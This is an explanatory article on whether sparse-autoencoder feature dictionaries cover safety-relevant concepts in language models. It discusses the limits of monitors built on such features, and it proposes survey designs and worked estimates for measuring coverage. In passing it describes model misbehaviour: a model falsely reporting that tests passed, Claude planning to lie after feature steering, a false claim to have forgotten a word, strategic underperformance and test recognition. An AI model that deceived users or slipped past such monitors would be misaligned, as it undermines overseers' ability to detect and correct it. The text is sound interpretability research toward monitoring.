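# How completely learned feature dictionaries cover safety-relevant concepts in language models

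## What a feature dictionary is and what counts as covering a concept

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in a language model's internal activations, each intended to represent one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in code or telling a lie. To build one, researchers record the model's activations over a large body of text and train a small neural network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find directions that recur in them. They work out what each direction responds to only after training. Each entry in the dictionary consists of a direction and the rule for when it fires.

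Some entries seem to represent concepts a safety researcher would want to monitor. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports entries for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and the development of biological weapons in SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers have since disagreed about how useful SAEs are. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025, after SAEs did worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful requests, while Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls SAEs a valuable tool. A dictionary's coverage is the share of the safety-relevant concepts in a model that get a usable entry. Nobody has measured this share, and defining it takes care.

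### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is often in the thousands. Later layers take these vectors as input, so the vectors must encode, in some form, whatever the model has computed about the text so far.

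The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about that form. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, each concept $i$ has its own direction $\mathbf{a}_i$, and the activation is a weighted sum

$$\mathbf{x} = z_1\mathbf{a}_1 + z_2\mathbf{a}_2 + \dots + z_m\mathbf{a}_m ,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength with which concept $i$ is present. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen".

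In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Plenty of evidence supports the weak version, including for truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, but finding a direction for one concept does not show that another concept has one, or that the same concept has one in another model or at another layer.

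The sum can have far more terms than $\mathbf{x}$ has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they produced it in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more of them at overlapping angles. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active too. This does little harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features are seldom active together.

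*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions $d$ a layer needs to store $m$ concepts when at most $k$ are active at once. For a linear readout to recover every concept to a fixed accuracy, on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. Because $m$ appears only inside the logarithm, each fixed addition to $d$ multiplies the number of concepts that fit. A nonlinear readout needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, so a layer can store concepts as directions that linear tools can't recover. This matters for SAEs because their encoder is close to linear.

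Superposition is the usual reason for learning a dictionary instead of inspecting neurons one by one. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks form as sparse a basis as SAEs do.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds the dictionary

The job of an SAE is to undo the sum. From activations alone, it has to find the directions and also, for each token, the few that are in play. In the form that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes a value for each of $F$ entries,

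$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entry fires if $f_i$ is above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from whatever fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

The vectors $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts all of these numbers together to make the following loss small on average:

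$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries at once. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the matching $\mathbf{d}_i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that a high value loses information, while a low one leaves so many entries active that they become harder to interpret. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values.

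The width of a dictionary is its number of entries, $F$. Its L0 is the average number of entries that fire on one token. A transcoder is a variant of an SAE that predicts a model component's output from the component's input, whereas a standard SAE rebuilds its own input. A crosscoder rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared set of entries.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest, about 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they never fired over ten million tokens, which left about 12 million alive.

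The training loss rewards describing the activations accurately with few active features. It does not refer to human concepts, but the hope is that the learned features will correspond to them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a synthetic test in which three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance, so a good reconstruction score does not show good coverage.

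### Precision, recall and F1

We can measure how well an entry matches a concept by treating the entry as a classifier, as *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does. When the entry fires, it predicts that the concept is present, and otherwise that it is absent. Precision ($P$) is the share of the entry's firings where the concept is present, and recall ($R$) is the share of the concept's occurrences where the entry fires. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is high only when precision and recall are both high.

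Suppose that 200 of 10,000 passages contain a lie, and that an entry fires on 150 passages, 120 of them lies. Its precision is 120/150, or 0.80, its recall is 120/200, or 0.60, and its F1 is about 0.69. Its accuracy of 98.9% is misleadingly high, because an entry that never fired would be right on 98% of passages.

Precision also depends on how common lies are. The entry in the example fires wrongly on 30 of 9,800 honest passages, about 0.3%. If only one passage in 10,000 contained a lie, a million passages would produce 60 correct alarms and roughly 3,060 false ones, and precision would drop to 2%. A monitor for rare misconduct has to work under such conditions. Counting only strong activations as firing can raise precision, but it lowers recall. Templeton and colleagues found that strong activations fit their entries' descriptions better than weak ones.

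Recall is harder to measure than precision. Researchers normally find out what an entry does by reading the passages on which it fires, so they don't see the passages it missed. Templeton and colleagues scored precision, which they call specificity, by having another model rate about a thousand activations per entry. They reported much more trouble measuring recall, which they call sensitivity, because that requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

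### Coverage as a fraction

With these measures coverage can be written down:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of concepts in } C \text{ that have a clean entry}}{\text{number of concepts in } C}$$

Here $C$ is a stated list of concepts, each shown to be represented in the model. A clean entry is a single entry that fires on nearly all cases of the concept and on little else, and whose label names the concept. The numerator and denominator of the fraction are both hard to determine.

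Measuring coverage as a fraction requires a list of concepts to count against, and no natural list exists. Smith and colleagues point out that SAEs have no ground truth of "true" features, and doubt whether such a set exists. Someone therefore has to choose how finely to divide the concepts. A dictionary scores either 0 or 1 on deception if the list treats it as one item, but the same dictionary may score anywhere between 0 and 1 if the list has separate items for bluffing, omission, flattery and forged evidence.

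We also need evidence that the model represents each concept in the denominator, because a dictionary shouldn't be penalised for lacking a concept that the model lacks. Some of this evidence can come from the model's behaviour. For example, when Templeton and colleagues looked for entries for the London boroughs, they checked that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked. This shows that the information is somewhere in the model, but not that it is in the layer the SAE was trained on. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, gives evidence about a particular layer.

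Even then, the list may use different concepts from the model. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece did poorly, at 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A researcher with "black" and "white" on the list would have recorded both as concepts that the model barely represents linearly, even though it represents the same pieces linearly by which player they belong to. Nobody knows how many items on a typical safety list have this problem.

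Counting covered concepts requires a test for whether a dictionary entry cleanly matches a concept, and a loose test can give high coverage even without a trained dictionary. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates this with vectors computed from satellite data. It counted a class as covered if at least one entry separated it from the rest with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. By that rule, the SAEs covered between 111 and 146 of 159 classes. The raw vectors, with no dictionary, covered 151, and an untrained dictionary of random directions covered 120 in one setting.

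Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a stricter procedure for image models. For each attribute that people had labelled, they took the entry with the best F1, averaged these scores over all attributes, and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The subtraction matters because a wider dictionary offers more candidates, and the best of many random candidates can score fairly well. For coverage as defined here, the number of concepts above a threshold is more informative than the average score. A mean F1 of 0.6 could come from a dictionary that scores 0.6 on every concept, or from one that captures 60% of the concepts perfectly and misses the rest.

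Klotz and colleagues also edited images so that exactly one attribute changed, and checked whether the matched entries responded. The edits reveal when an entry scores well on F1 only because it tracks something that usually accompanies the attribute. Wider dictionaries did better on the matching score but tended to do worse on the edits.

### Five outcomes for a concept

A yes-or-no answer about whether a dictionary covers a concept leaves out differences that matter to anyone building a monitor, a program that tracks chosen entries while the model is in use and raises an alarm. A search of the dictionary for a concept that the model represents can have five outcomes.

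| Outcome | What the tests find | What it means for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean entry | One entry with high precision, high recall and a fitting label | Watch that entry |
| Entry with holes | High precision, low recall | An alarm is informative, silence is not |
| Spread concept | No single entry does well, but several together do | Someone needs labelled cases to find and combine the entries |
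| Mislabelled entry | High precision and recall, but a label that names something else | A search by label misses it, and a reader misunderstands its alarms |
| Nothing found | Neither one entry nor a small group beats an untrained dictionary | The monitor needs another method, such as a probe |

Holes are the easiest of these to miss, because the entry looks fine on inspection. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of an entry for harmful requests. Every passage on which it fires may be a harmful request, but that doesn't show how many other harmful requests it misses. They had a language model write ten new passages resembling those on which an entry fired, and counted how many made it fire. They used a million-entry dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among 1,347 entries with high interpretability scores,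 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real activating passages, so the failures were due to the entries rather than the new passages. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrower entry takes over some of a general entry's cases.

The six per cent figure is a share of well-scored entries, so it is weak evidence about how well the dictionary covers concepts. Tian and colleagues dropped any entry with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, which probably excluded many entries for rare safety concepts. They also measured each entry against its own examples. An entry that fired on every lie in a courtroom drama and on no other lie would pass their test perfectly and still miss most lies. One advantage of the test is that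 it never uses the entry's label, so a low score cannot come from a bad description. This separates entries that miss examples they should fire on from entries that are mislabelled.

A concept can be spread over several entries in two ways. It may be divided into sub-cases, so that one entry covers lies about money and another covers lies about health. Or it may be represented by the overlap of broader entries. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify by firing "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. Klotz and colleagues count an attribute as present when any of several entries fires. That rule works for sub-cases but not for overlaps, because each broad entry also fires on inputs outside the concept. A k-sparse probe, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of a few entries' activations, can detect both kinds of concept.

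Finding no entry for a concept is the least conclusive result. In a similar case, Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, while no single entry detected it well. One possible explanation they give is that the model has no unified concept of harmful intent, so the probe was combining many smaller concepts and the SAE worked as intended. Another is that the model has the concept but the SAE failed to learn it. Only the second would be a gap in coverage, but a monitoring team would lack an entry for harmful intent in either case.

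### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

Many safety concepts can refer to either a topic in text or a model's own behavior, and the topic is much easier to find. For example, people write about deception, and a model may also deceive a user while answering. Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

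Their own entries show why the warning is needed. One labelled for biding time and hiding strength fires on characters who wait years for revenge and on an army too weak to attack. Another, for treacherous turns, fires on companies that win users' trust and then introduce advertisements. These are passages by people about people, and the SAEs' training text contained no conversations in Claude's chat format. The entries that *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists under deception have labels such as "secret", "reveal", "disclosure" and "confidentiality and secrecy". These labels also name topics, so an honest answer about trade secrets could plausibly activate these entries.

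A topic entry may still be related to the corresponding act. When Templeton and colleagues raised an entry for secrecy to five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This is evidence that forcing the entry can produce deception, but a monitor needs the entry to fire when the model deceives without intervention, which this trial did not test. In another trial, they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although its architecture makes this impossible. They noticed that an entry for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the false answer. Raising that entry made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. This is a single prompt, but someone watching only for entries with "deception" in the label would have missed this useful entry.

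To distinguish text about a concept from an act of it, a test needs cases where only one is present. Smith and colleagues constructed such cases for harmful intent by taking dangerous requests and asking the model only to count the words or repeat the text in capitals. The wording stays alarming but the request becomes harmless, so these cases reveal whether an entry only tracks alarming words. For deception, one such case is an accurate summary of a spy novel, which describes plenty of deceit but contains no lie by the model. Another is a model's report that all tests have passed when it never ran them, which is a lie but never mentions deceit. An entry could score an F1 of 0.95 on the spy novel summaries and close to zero on the false reports, so a list of concepts for measuring coverage should include "the text is about deception" and "the model is deceiving its user" as separate items,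 each with its own labelled cases.

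## Surveys that look for named concepts in a dictionary

The most direct way to estimate coverage is to take a list of named concepts and look for each one in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with three dictionaries they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, and the concepts, such as boroughs, chemical elements and vegetables, had no connection to safety. The survey is still worth describing in detail because it shows how coverage depends on dictionary size, and because most later work counts something other than covered concepts.

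### Looking up the London boroughs

The "Feature Completeness" survey handled one concept at a time. The researchers gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five entries that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote a label for each entry, based on text that makes it fire. A person read the labels and judged whether any of them identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the entry responds to. A label describing mid-twentieth-century physicists, with Feynman as one example, would fail, but it would just pass if it added that the entry responds especially to Feynman.

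On this test, the largest dictionary had entries for about 60% of London's 32 boroughs, or about 19. It has 34 million entries, of which about 12 million are alive. Claude could name all the boroughs and tens of streets in many of them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the missing entries.

Some parts of the procedure make the 60% too low. Up to about 300 entries fire on an average token, but an entry for Hackney that ranked sixth in strength would count as missing. An entry with a bad label would also count as missing. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes an entry that was automatically labelled "God's omnipresence and timeless nature" but fired on flattery so extravagant that it borrowed religious language. People relabelled it as sycophantic praise, but a search for sycophancy in the original labels would have missed it.

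Other parts of the method make the figure too high. The survey tests only a label and one positive case, so it doesn't measure precision or recall. Nobody checked whether the entry for Hackney also fires on Islington, or whether it still fires when Hackney appears partway through a crime report. The survey also counts a concept as covered when an entry matches only part of it. That hardly matters for boroughs, but it would matter a great deal for deception, where a single entry for lies about money would count as covering the whole concept.

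*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 36 SAEs for 26 very simple concepts, the first letters of words, and picked the best entry for each letter in each SAE. In only 5% of the 936 combinations did the tokens that activate the entry closely match the tokens that start with the letter. The most common result, at 55%, was an entry that activated on nearly all of the letter's tokens (the median recall was 0.97) but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, which implies a precision of a little over a third. These entries seem to represent something like "this letter near the start of the word". A survey that required only high recall would have passed at least 60% of the combinations instead of 5%, and the entries' labels would probably have looked correct.

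### How rare a concept can be and still get an entry

Templeton and colleagues also asked what determines whether a concept gets an entry. They used four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose both common and rare concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. To estimate how often each concept occurs in the SAE's training text, they searched a similar body of text for the word with a space on either side. This estimate is inaccurate for a few words, such as "lead", which is an element but more often a verb.

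Elements that the text mentions often almost always had an entry, and those it mentions rarely or never did not. The pattern was similar in all four categories. Larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts, and when the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive entries in the dictionary, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. So, for a concept that makes up a fraction $f$ of tokens and a dictionary with $N$ alive entries,

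$$\Pr(\text{the concept has an entry}) \approx g(f N),$$

where $g$ is a single S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of $fN$. It passes 50% slightly below $fN = 1$. In other words, a dictionary has even odds of including a concept whose frequency is slightly below one in $N$.

About 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live entries. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the 50% point moved from roughly one mention per million tokens to one per 12 million. Because so many entries were dead, a dictionary with 32 times the nominal width reached concepts only about 12 times rarer.

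For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens ($f = 10^{-9}$), $fN$ in the largest dictionary is about 0.012, which is far down the curve. To have even odds of containing the concept, a dictionary would need about a billion alive entries, some 83 times as many as the largest one has. If 65% of entries were again dead, its total width would be nearly 3 billion. Templeton and colleagues note that if an SAE must see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the amount of training text it needs also rises in proportion to the number of entries.

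The researchers did not establish why frequency has this effect, or whether frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Claude's matters. The two sets of text were very similar, so a word that was rare in one was also rare in the other. A rare element could lack a dictionary entry because the SAE hardly saw it or because Claude represents it only weakly.

### Later surveys and what they count

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a safety version of this survey, but it searches in the other direction. It trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and looked for entries related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. It used pairs of prompts that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether a risky concept is present. For example, one pair describes the same photograph with revealing clothes and with modest ones. Using a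 benchmark of more than 70 risk categories, it kept entries that fired mostly on the risky versions and labeled 1,758 safety-related entries.

This figure counts entries, so it doesn't show how many concepts are covered. A thousand of the entries could belong to ten categories while other categories have none. The filter was also much too loose to ensure clean entries. An entry needed a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2, so it could miss almost four fifths of the cases in its category. Weng and colleagues chose this deliberately because they expected a typical entry to represent a narrow sub-concept. They also measured precision on a test set in which half the prompts were risky. An entry that barely meets both thresholds fires on 20% of risky prompts and about 7% of the matched harmless ones. If only one prompt in a thousand were risky and the same rates held, about 0.3% of the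 prompts it fired on would be risky. It would probably fire less often on ordinary harmless prompts than on the test's harmless prompts, which are near-copies of risky ones, but its precision would still be much lower than in the test.

The number of safety entries also depends heavily on how many entries the SAE allows to fire at once (its L0). Using dictionaries of the same width on the same layer of the same model, Weng and colleagues found 366 safety entries when 20 entries could fire at once, 1,160 with 200, 775 with 500, 264 with 1,000 and none with 2,000. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), which does measure coverage of a list of human concepts, found a similar effect in image models. Its coverage score rose as more entries could fire, but levelled off once the dictionary passed a certain width. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret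 without the L0.

Weng and colleagues report a gap that labels alone would not have revealed. They asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites and measured the activation of three entries closely tied to adult content. The model confidently described onlyfans.com as an adult site, but all three entries barely activated. Either other entries represented the adult content, or the model links that site only weakly to explicit content. The taxonomy also has gaps, which matter more for AI safety. Its four domains concern the content of text, and the paper leaves subjects such as deceptive alignment and self-replication for future work.

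### Sampling concepts and sampling entries

A survey can start from a list of concepts and look for matching entries, or start from the entries and test how good they are. The two approaches can give opposite impressions of the same dictionary. A dictionary with 10,000 flawless entries, all for chemical compounds, would get a perfect score on a random sample of its entries and zero on a list of safety concepts. Splitting also distorts a sample of entries. If a dictionary has 50 entries for kinds of insult and one for blackmail, a random draw is 50 times as likely to pick an insult entry as the blackmail entry.

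Sampling entries is still useful for checking the quality of those that exist. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues for testing entries without a written label, as Tian and colleagues do in their sensitivity test. They measured sensitivity as the share of newly written passages that make an entry fire, and found that it fell from an average of 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 entries to between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The decline remained after they controlled for how often entries fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tried at smaller sizes. Allowing more entries to fire at once raised sensitivity somewhat.

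Together with the Claude 3 Sonnet survey, this suggests that a wider dictionary has features for more concepts, but that those features miss more of the cases where their concepts appear. A survey based on labels will detect the added concepts but not the missed cases. The number of clean features could rise or fall depending on the recall threshold, and neither study measured this.

Of the 10,000 entries that Tian and colleagues drew from the million-entry dictionary, only 2,061 fired often enough to test and kept firing when the researchers shortened the passages. To be tested, an entry needed at least 15 examples in two million tokens, or about one per 133,000. In the Claude survey, the rarest concepts that a dictionary with a million alive entries could include appeared about once in a million tokens. Two million tokens would contain about two mentions of such a concept, too few for this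 test to measure how sensitive its entry is.

Anyone averaging over entries must also decide how much each should count. Suppose entry $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens and has an interpretability score $s_i$, which measures how well a model can predict the entry's activations from its label. The usual average treats all $F$ entries alike, whereas Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting one that weights them by how often they fire:

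$$S_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i s_i, \qquad S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Their argument uses a deliberately absurd dictionary. A few of its entries rebuild the whole activation in some uninterpretable way, and the rest fire on particular pairs of adjacent words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99,000 word-pair entries each fire on one token in 100,000 and score 1, while 1,000 uninterpretable entries each fire on half of all tokens and score 0. The uniform average is 0.99. The average weighted by how often each entry fires is about 0.002, which describes much better what a person would see on opening any passage and reading the labels of the active entries.

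In their comparison of several SAE designs, the uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that entries generally become less interpretable as L0 rises. At every level of sparsity, entries that fired more often tended to score worse.

Frequency weighting is the wrong choice for rare safety concepts, though. With an L0 of 100, an entry that fires once in ten million tokens has a weight of one billionth in the average, so a dictionary could lose its only entry for sabotage without visibly changing the score. The weighted score is a good measure of how readable a dictionary is on ordinary text, but a survey of safety coverage has to count concepts equally or weight them by the harm they could signal.

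A related measure is also biased towards ordinary concepts. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) takes passages whose main concepts people have written down, and checks how many of those concepts appear among the labels a method returns. This is a form of coverage, and the paper found that SAE labels were often generic. But the measure only tests for concepts that are a main subject of some passage. A model's suspicion that it is being tested would rarely be included, even if it were present.

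### Designing a survey of safety concepts

None of these studies measures coverage of safety concepts, but together they contain most of the parts needed for a survey that would. A robotics study provides a useful model for combining them. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained SAEs on the networks that control robot arms. Before examining any activations, they fixed a list of concepts. Some describe the state of the world, such as the bowl being in the gripper, and others describe what the network is about to do, such as closing the gripper next. A dictionary entry got a name from the list only if its precision and recall both cleared a minimum, and it kept the name only if both did so again on new episodes. Its activations also had to be spread over several episodes. No individual neurons or random directions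 received names under these rules.

Ahmed and colleagues adopted them partly because earlier researchers had judged that, in similar networks, at most one entry in ten was general and the rest had memorised particular scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute that result to an SAE that averaged over all the tokens in a frame, and to names that a person assigned by inspection and never tested. If they are right, details of the procedure can determine whether a dictionary looks useful or nearly empty.

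For language models, the list of concepts is the hardest part to get right. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) built one by having GPT-4o go through BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and list every word or phrase that bears on the safety of each text. It then removed near-duplicates (phrases whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8), which left 483 concepts. The method is inexpensive and repeatable. However, the similarity threshold determines how finely the list separates concepts, and therefore the denominator of the coverage fraction. A list of words and phrases found in texts will also consist largely of topics, so concepts about the model's own conduct or situation, such as concealing a mistake from the user or recognising a test, have to be added by hand from threat models and accounts of past incidents.

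A list of concepts used to measure a dictionary's coverage must not come from that dictionary. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes suites of up to 16,000 concepts, and its printed examples carry what look like the layer and index numbers of dictionary entries. This does no harm in a study that compares how interpretable and how useful dictionaries are, but using such a list to measure coverage would be circular, since every concept on it would already have an entry.

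Next, the surveyors should divide the list by frequency and by abstractness, and draw concepts from every group. Otherwise the result mostly reflects whichever kind of concept was easiest to write down. To estimate the frequency of a concept like lying, people or a language model would have to label a large random sample of text, because a word search won't find every case. Finding about ten cases of something that occurs once in ten million tokens means labeling 100 million tokens. Published ratings of abstractness exist for ordinary words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) combined four sets of them into a balanced list of 426 nouns, keeping only the words that scored highest in each category. Safety concepts such as "strategic underperformance" have no such ratings, so the surveyors would have to collect their own. They should also measure each entry's activation in the middle of a sentence,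 as the same paper does, because many entries don't activate on isolated words.

For each concept on the list, the surveyors then collect labelled passages, including hard negatives, and train a linear probe at the layer being studied. A concept that the probe detects on new passages goes into the denominator. The rest belong in a separate count, because a probe's failure may only mean that the model represents the concept nonlinearly.

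Finally, they look for the best entry. They should choose it using half of the passages and score it on the other half, because the best of many candidates can look good by luck. Suppose a concept has ten positive and ten negative passages, and each entry fires on a random half of all passages. Each entry then has a one in $2^{20}$ chance, or about one in 1.05 million, of classifying all 20 correctly. The smallest of the Claude dictionaries has exactly $2^{20}$ entries, so on average one of them would get a perfect score by chance. Real entries fire far less often, and not at random, but dictionaries can also be 30 times larger. Running the same procedure on an untrained dictionary of the same size shows how much luck still contributes to the score.

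If no single entry passes, surveyors can check whether the concept is spread over several. Klotz and colleagues do this for images. They pick the entry that fits best, set aside the cases it covers, and pick another for the remaining cases, repeating until the F1 score stops rising. Surveyors should report such a concept as spread, not as covered.

### A worked estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team draws 100 concepts at random from a longer list and confirms with probes that the model represents all of them. Testing every candidate entry on labelled passages would cost too much, so the team uses a language model as a judge. The judge is given each candidate's label and a few examples, and it marks 62 of the 100 concepts as having a clean entry.

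With $\hat p = 0.62$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.616 \pm 0.093,$$

or about 52% to 71%. This covers only the luck of the draw, meaning that a different 100 concepts from the same list would have given a somewhat different count.

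The judge makes mistakes as well. Suppose the team runs the full test on some of the concepts and finds that the judge has a sensitivity of 95% (it says yes for 95% of the concepts that do have a clean entry) and a specificity of 75% (it says no for 75% of those that don't). If the true coverage is $p$, the share of yes answers will be

$$q = 0.95\,p + 0.25\,(1-p).$$

Setting $q = 0.62$ and solving gives $p = 0.37/0.70$, or about 53%. Of the 62 yes answers, about 50 are correct and 12 are errors. The same correction gives an interval of roughly 39% to 66%, which would be wider if the team did not know the judge's error rates exactly. With a specificity of 65% the estimate would be 45%, and with 85% it would be 59%.

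For safety concepts, a sensitivity of 95% may be optimistic, given labels like the one about God's omnipresence. Specificity matters more in this example, and it might be low because a judge who reads a good label and a few good examples cannot notice the cases where the entry fails to fire.

The mix of concepts can matter more than either source of error. Suppose half of the 100 concepts are common and half are rare, and the judge's error rates are the same for both.

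| Invented sample | Concepts | Judge says yes | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50 | 45 (90%) | 93% |
| Rare | 50 | 17 (34%) | 13% |
| All | 100 | 62 (62%) | 53% |

About 11 of the 17 yes answers for rare concepts are errors. The corrected interval for the rare group runs from zero to about 33%, so this survey could not rule out that no rare concept has a clean entry. If 80% of the full list were rare, the estimate for the list would be 0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 13%, or about 29%. The team could then truthfully report a raw result of 62% even though the dictionary covered less than a third of the list.

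### Why deception may not behave like a chemical element

Surveys are still needed because estimating how often a safety concept occurs and reading its chances off the curve from the Claude dictionaries isn't reliable. That curve comes from words chosen for being easy to count. "Zirconium" is nearly always a mention of zirconium, and zirconium seldom comes up without the word. Deception is harder to count, because most lies contain no word for lying and most uses of the word "deception" occur in honest sentences.

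Researchers also disagree about what counts as deception. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* defines it as intentionally withholding information because of explicit instructions. Its prompts give the model a password to keep secret, and an answer counts as deceptive if it does not reveal the password. Many people would call that confidentiality rather than deception. Starting from words such as "private" and "confidential", the researchers traced connections between entries and collected 112 that they class as deception features. They acknowledge that there is no standard definition of such a feature.

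The result of the frequency calculation depends on how finely one divides the concept. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 10,000 belongs to a deceptive passage. That is 1,200 times the 50% point for 12 million alive entries, so the SAE should almost certainly have an entry for deception. But if the SAE divides deception into 2,000 equally common kinds, each occurs once in 20 million tokens and falls below the 50% point. There is usually one sensible way to divide things for an element, but there are several for refusal, even though it sounds like a simple behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looked for refusal in a dictionary for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and found a group of entries that included separate ones for the opening phrase, apologies, officialese and hedging.

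It also isn't obvious where in the text to read the activations. Templeton and colleagues read them at the last token of an element's name, where the name is complete. But whether "All the tests passed" is a lie depends on what happened much earlier in the conversation. When Smith and colleagues searched for harmful intent, taking the maximum activation over the whole prompt worked about as well as reading the marker that ends the user's turn, probably because the model had gathered the relevant information at that marker. The same may not hold for a deception that unfolds over many steps.

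The situational-awareness concept "I, the model, am being tested now" was almost absent from the text used to train the Claude dictionaries, because that text contained no conversations in the model's chat format. Applied strictly, the curve predicts no entry for this concept. Yet the text surely described exams, experiments and inspections, and an entry for one of those might also fire when the model recognises a test. For concepts that a model acquires mainly in later training, such as its own refusals, the frequency in the SAE's text can differ enormously from the frequency in the model's training. The noun survey cannot show which frequency matters for coverage, because the two were almost the same for the nouns it tested.

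If the noun result carries over to safety concepts, it probably does so only for rare ones. In a dictionary with $N$ alive entries, a safety concept much rarer than one in $N$ tokens is unlikely to have its own entry. A more common concept may still lack a clean entry because the SAE has divided it among several entries, or because its cases have too little in common for one direction to capture.

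## Comparisons between dictionaries and the evidence on feature splitting

Widening a dictionary adds entries for concepts that had none, which raises coverage, and divides concepts that already had an entry into more specific ones, which can lower it. The second effect is called feature splitting. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco at a width of 1 million, two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The later entries point in directions close to the original one, but each represents something more specific. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of entries about earthquakes, and none of the nearest entries in the 1-million dictionary seemed related to them.

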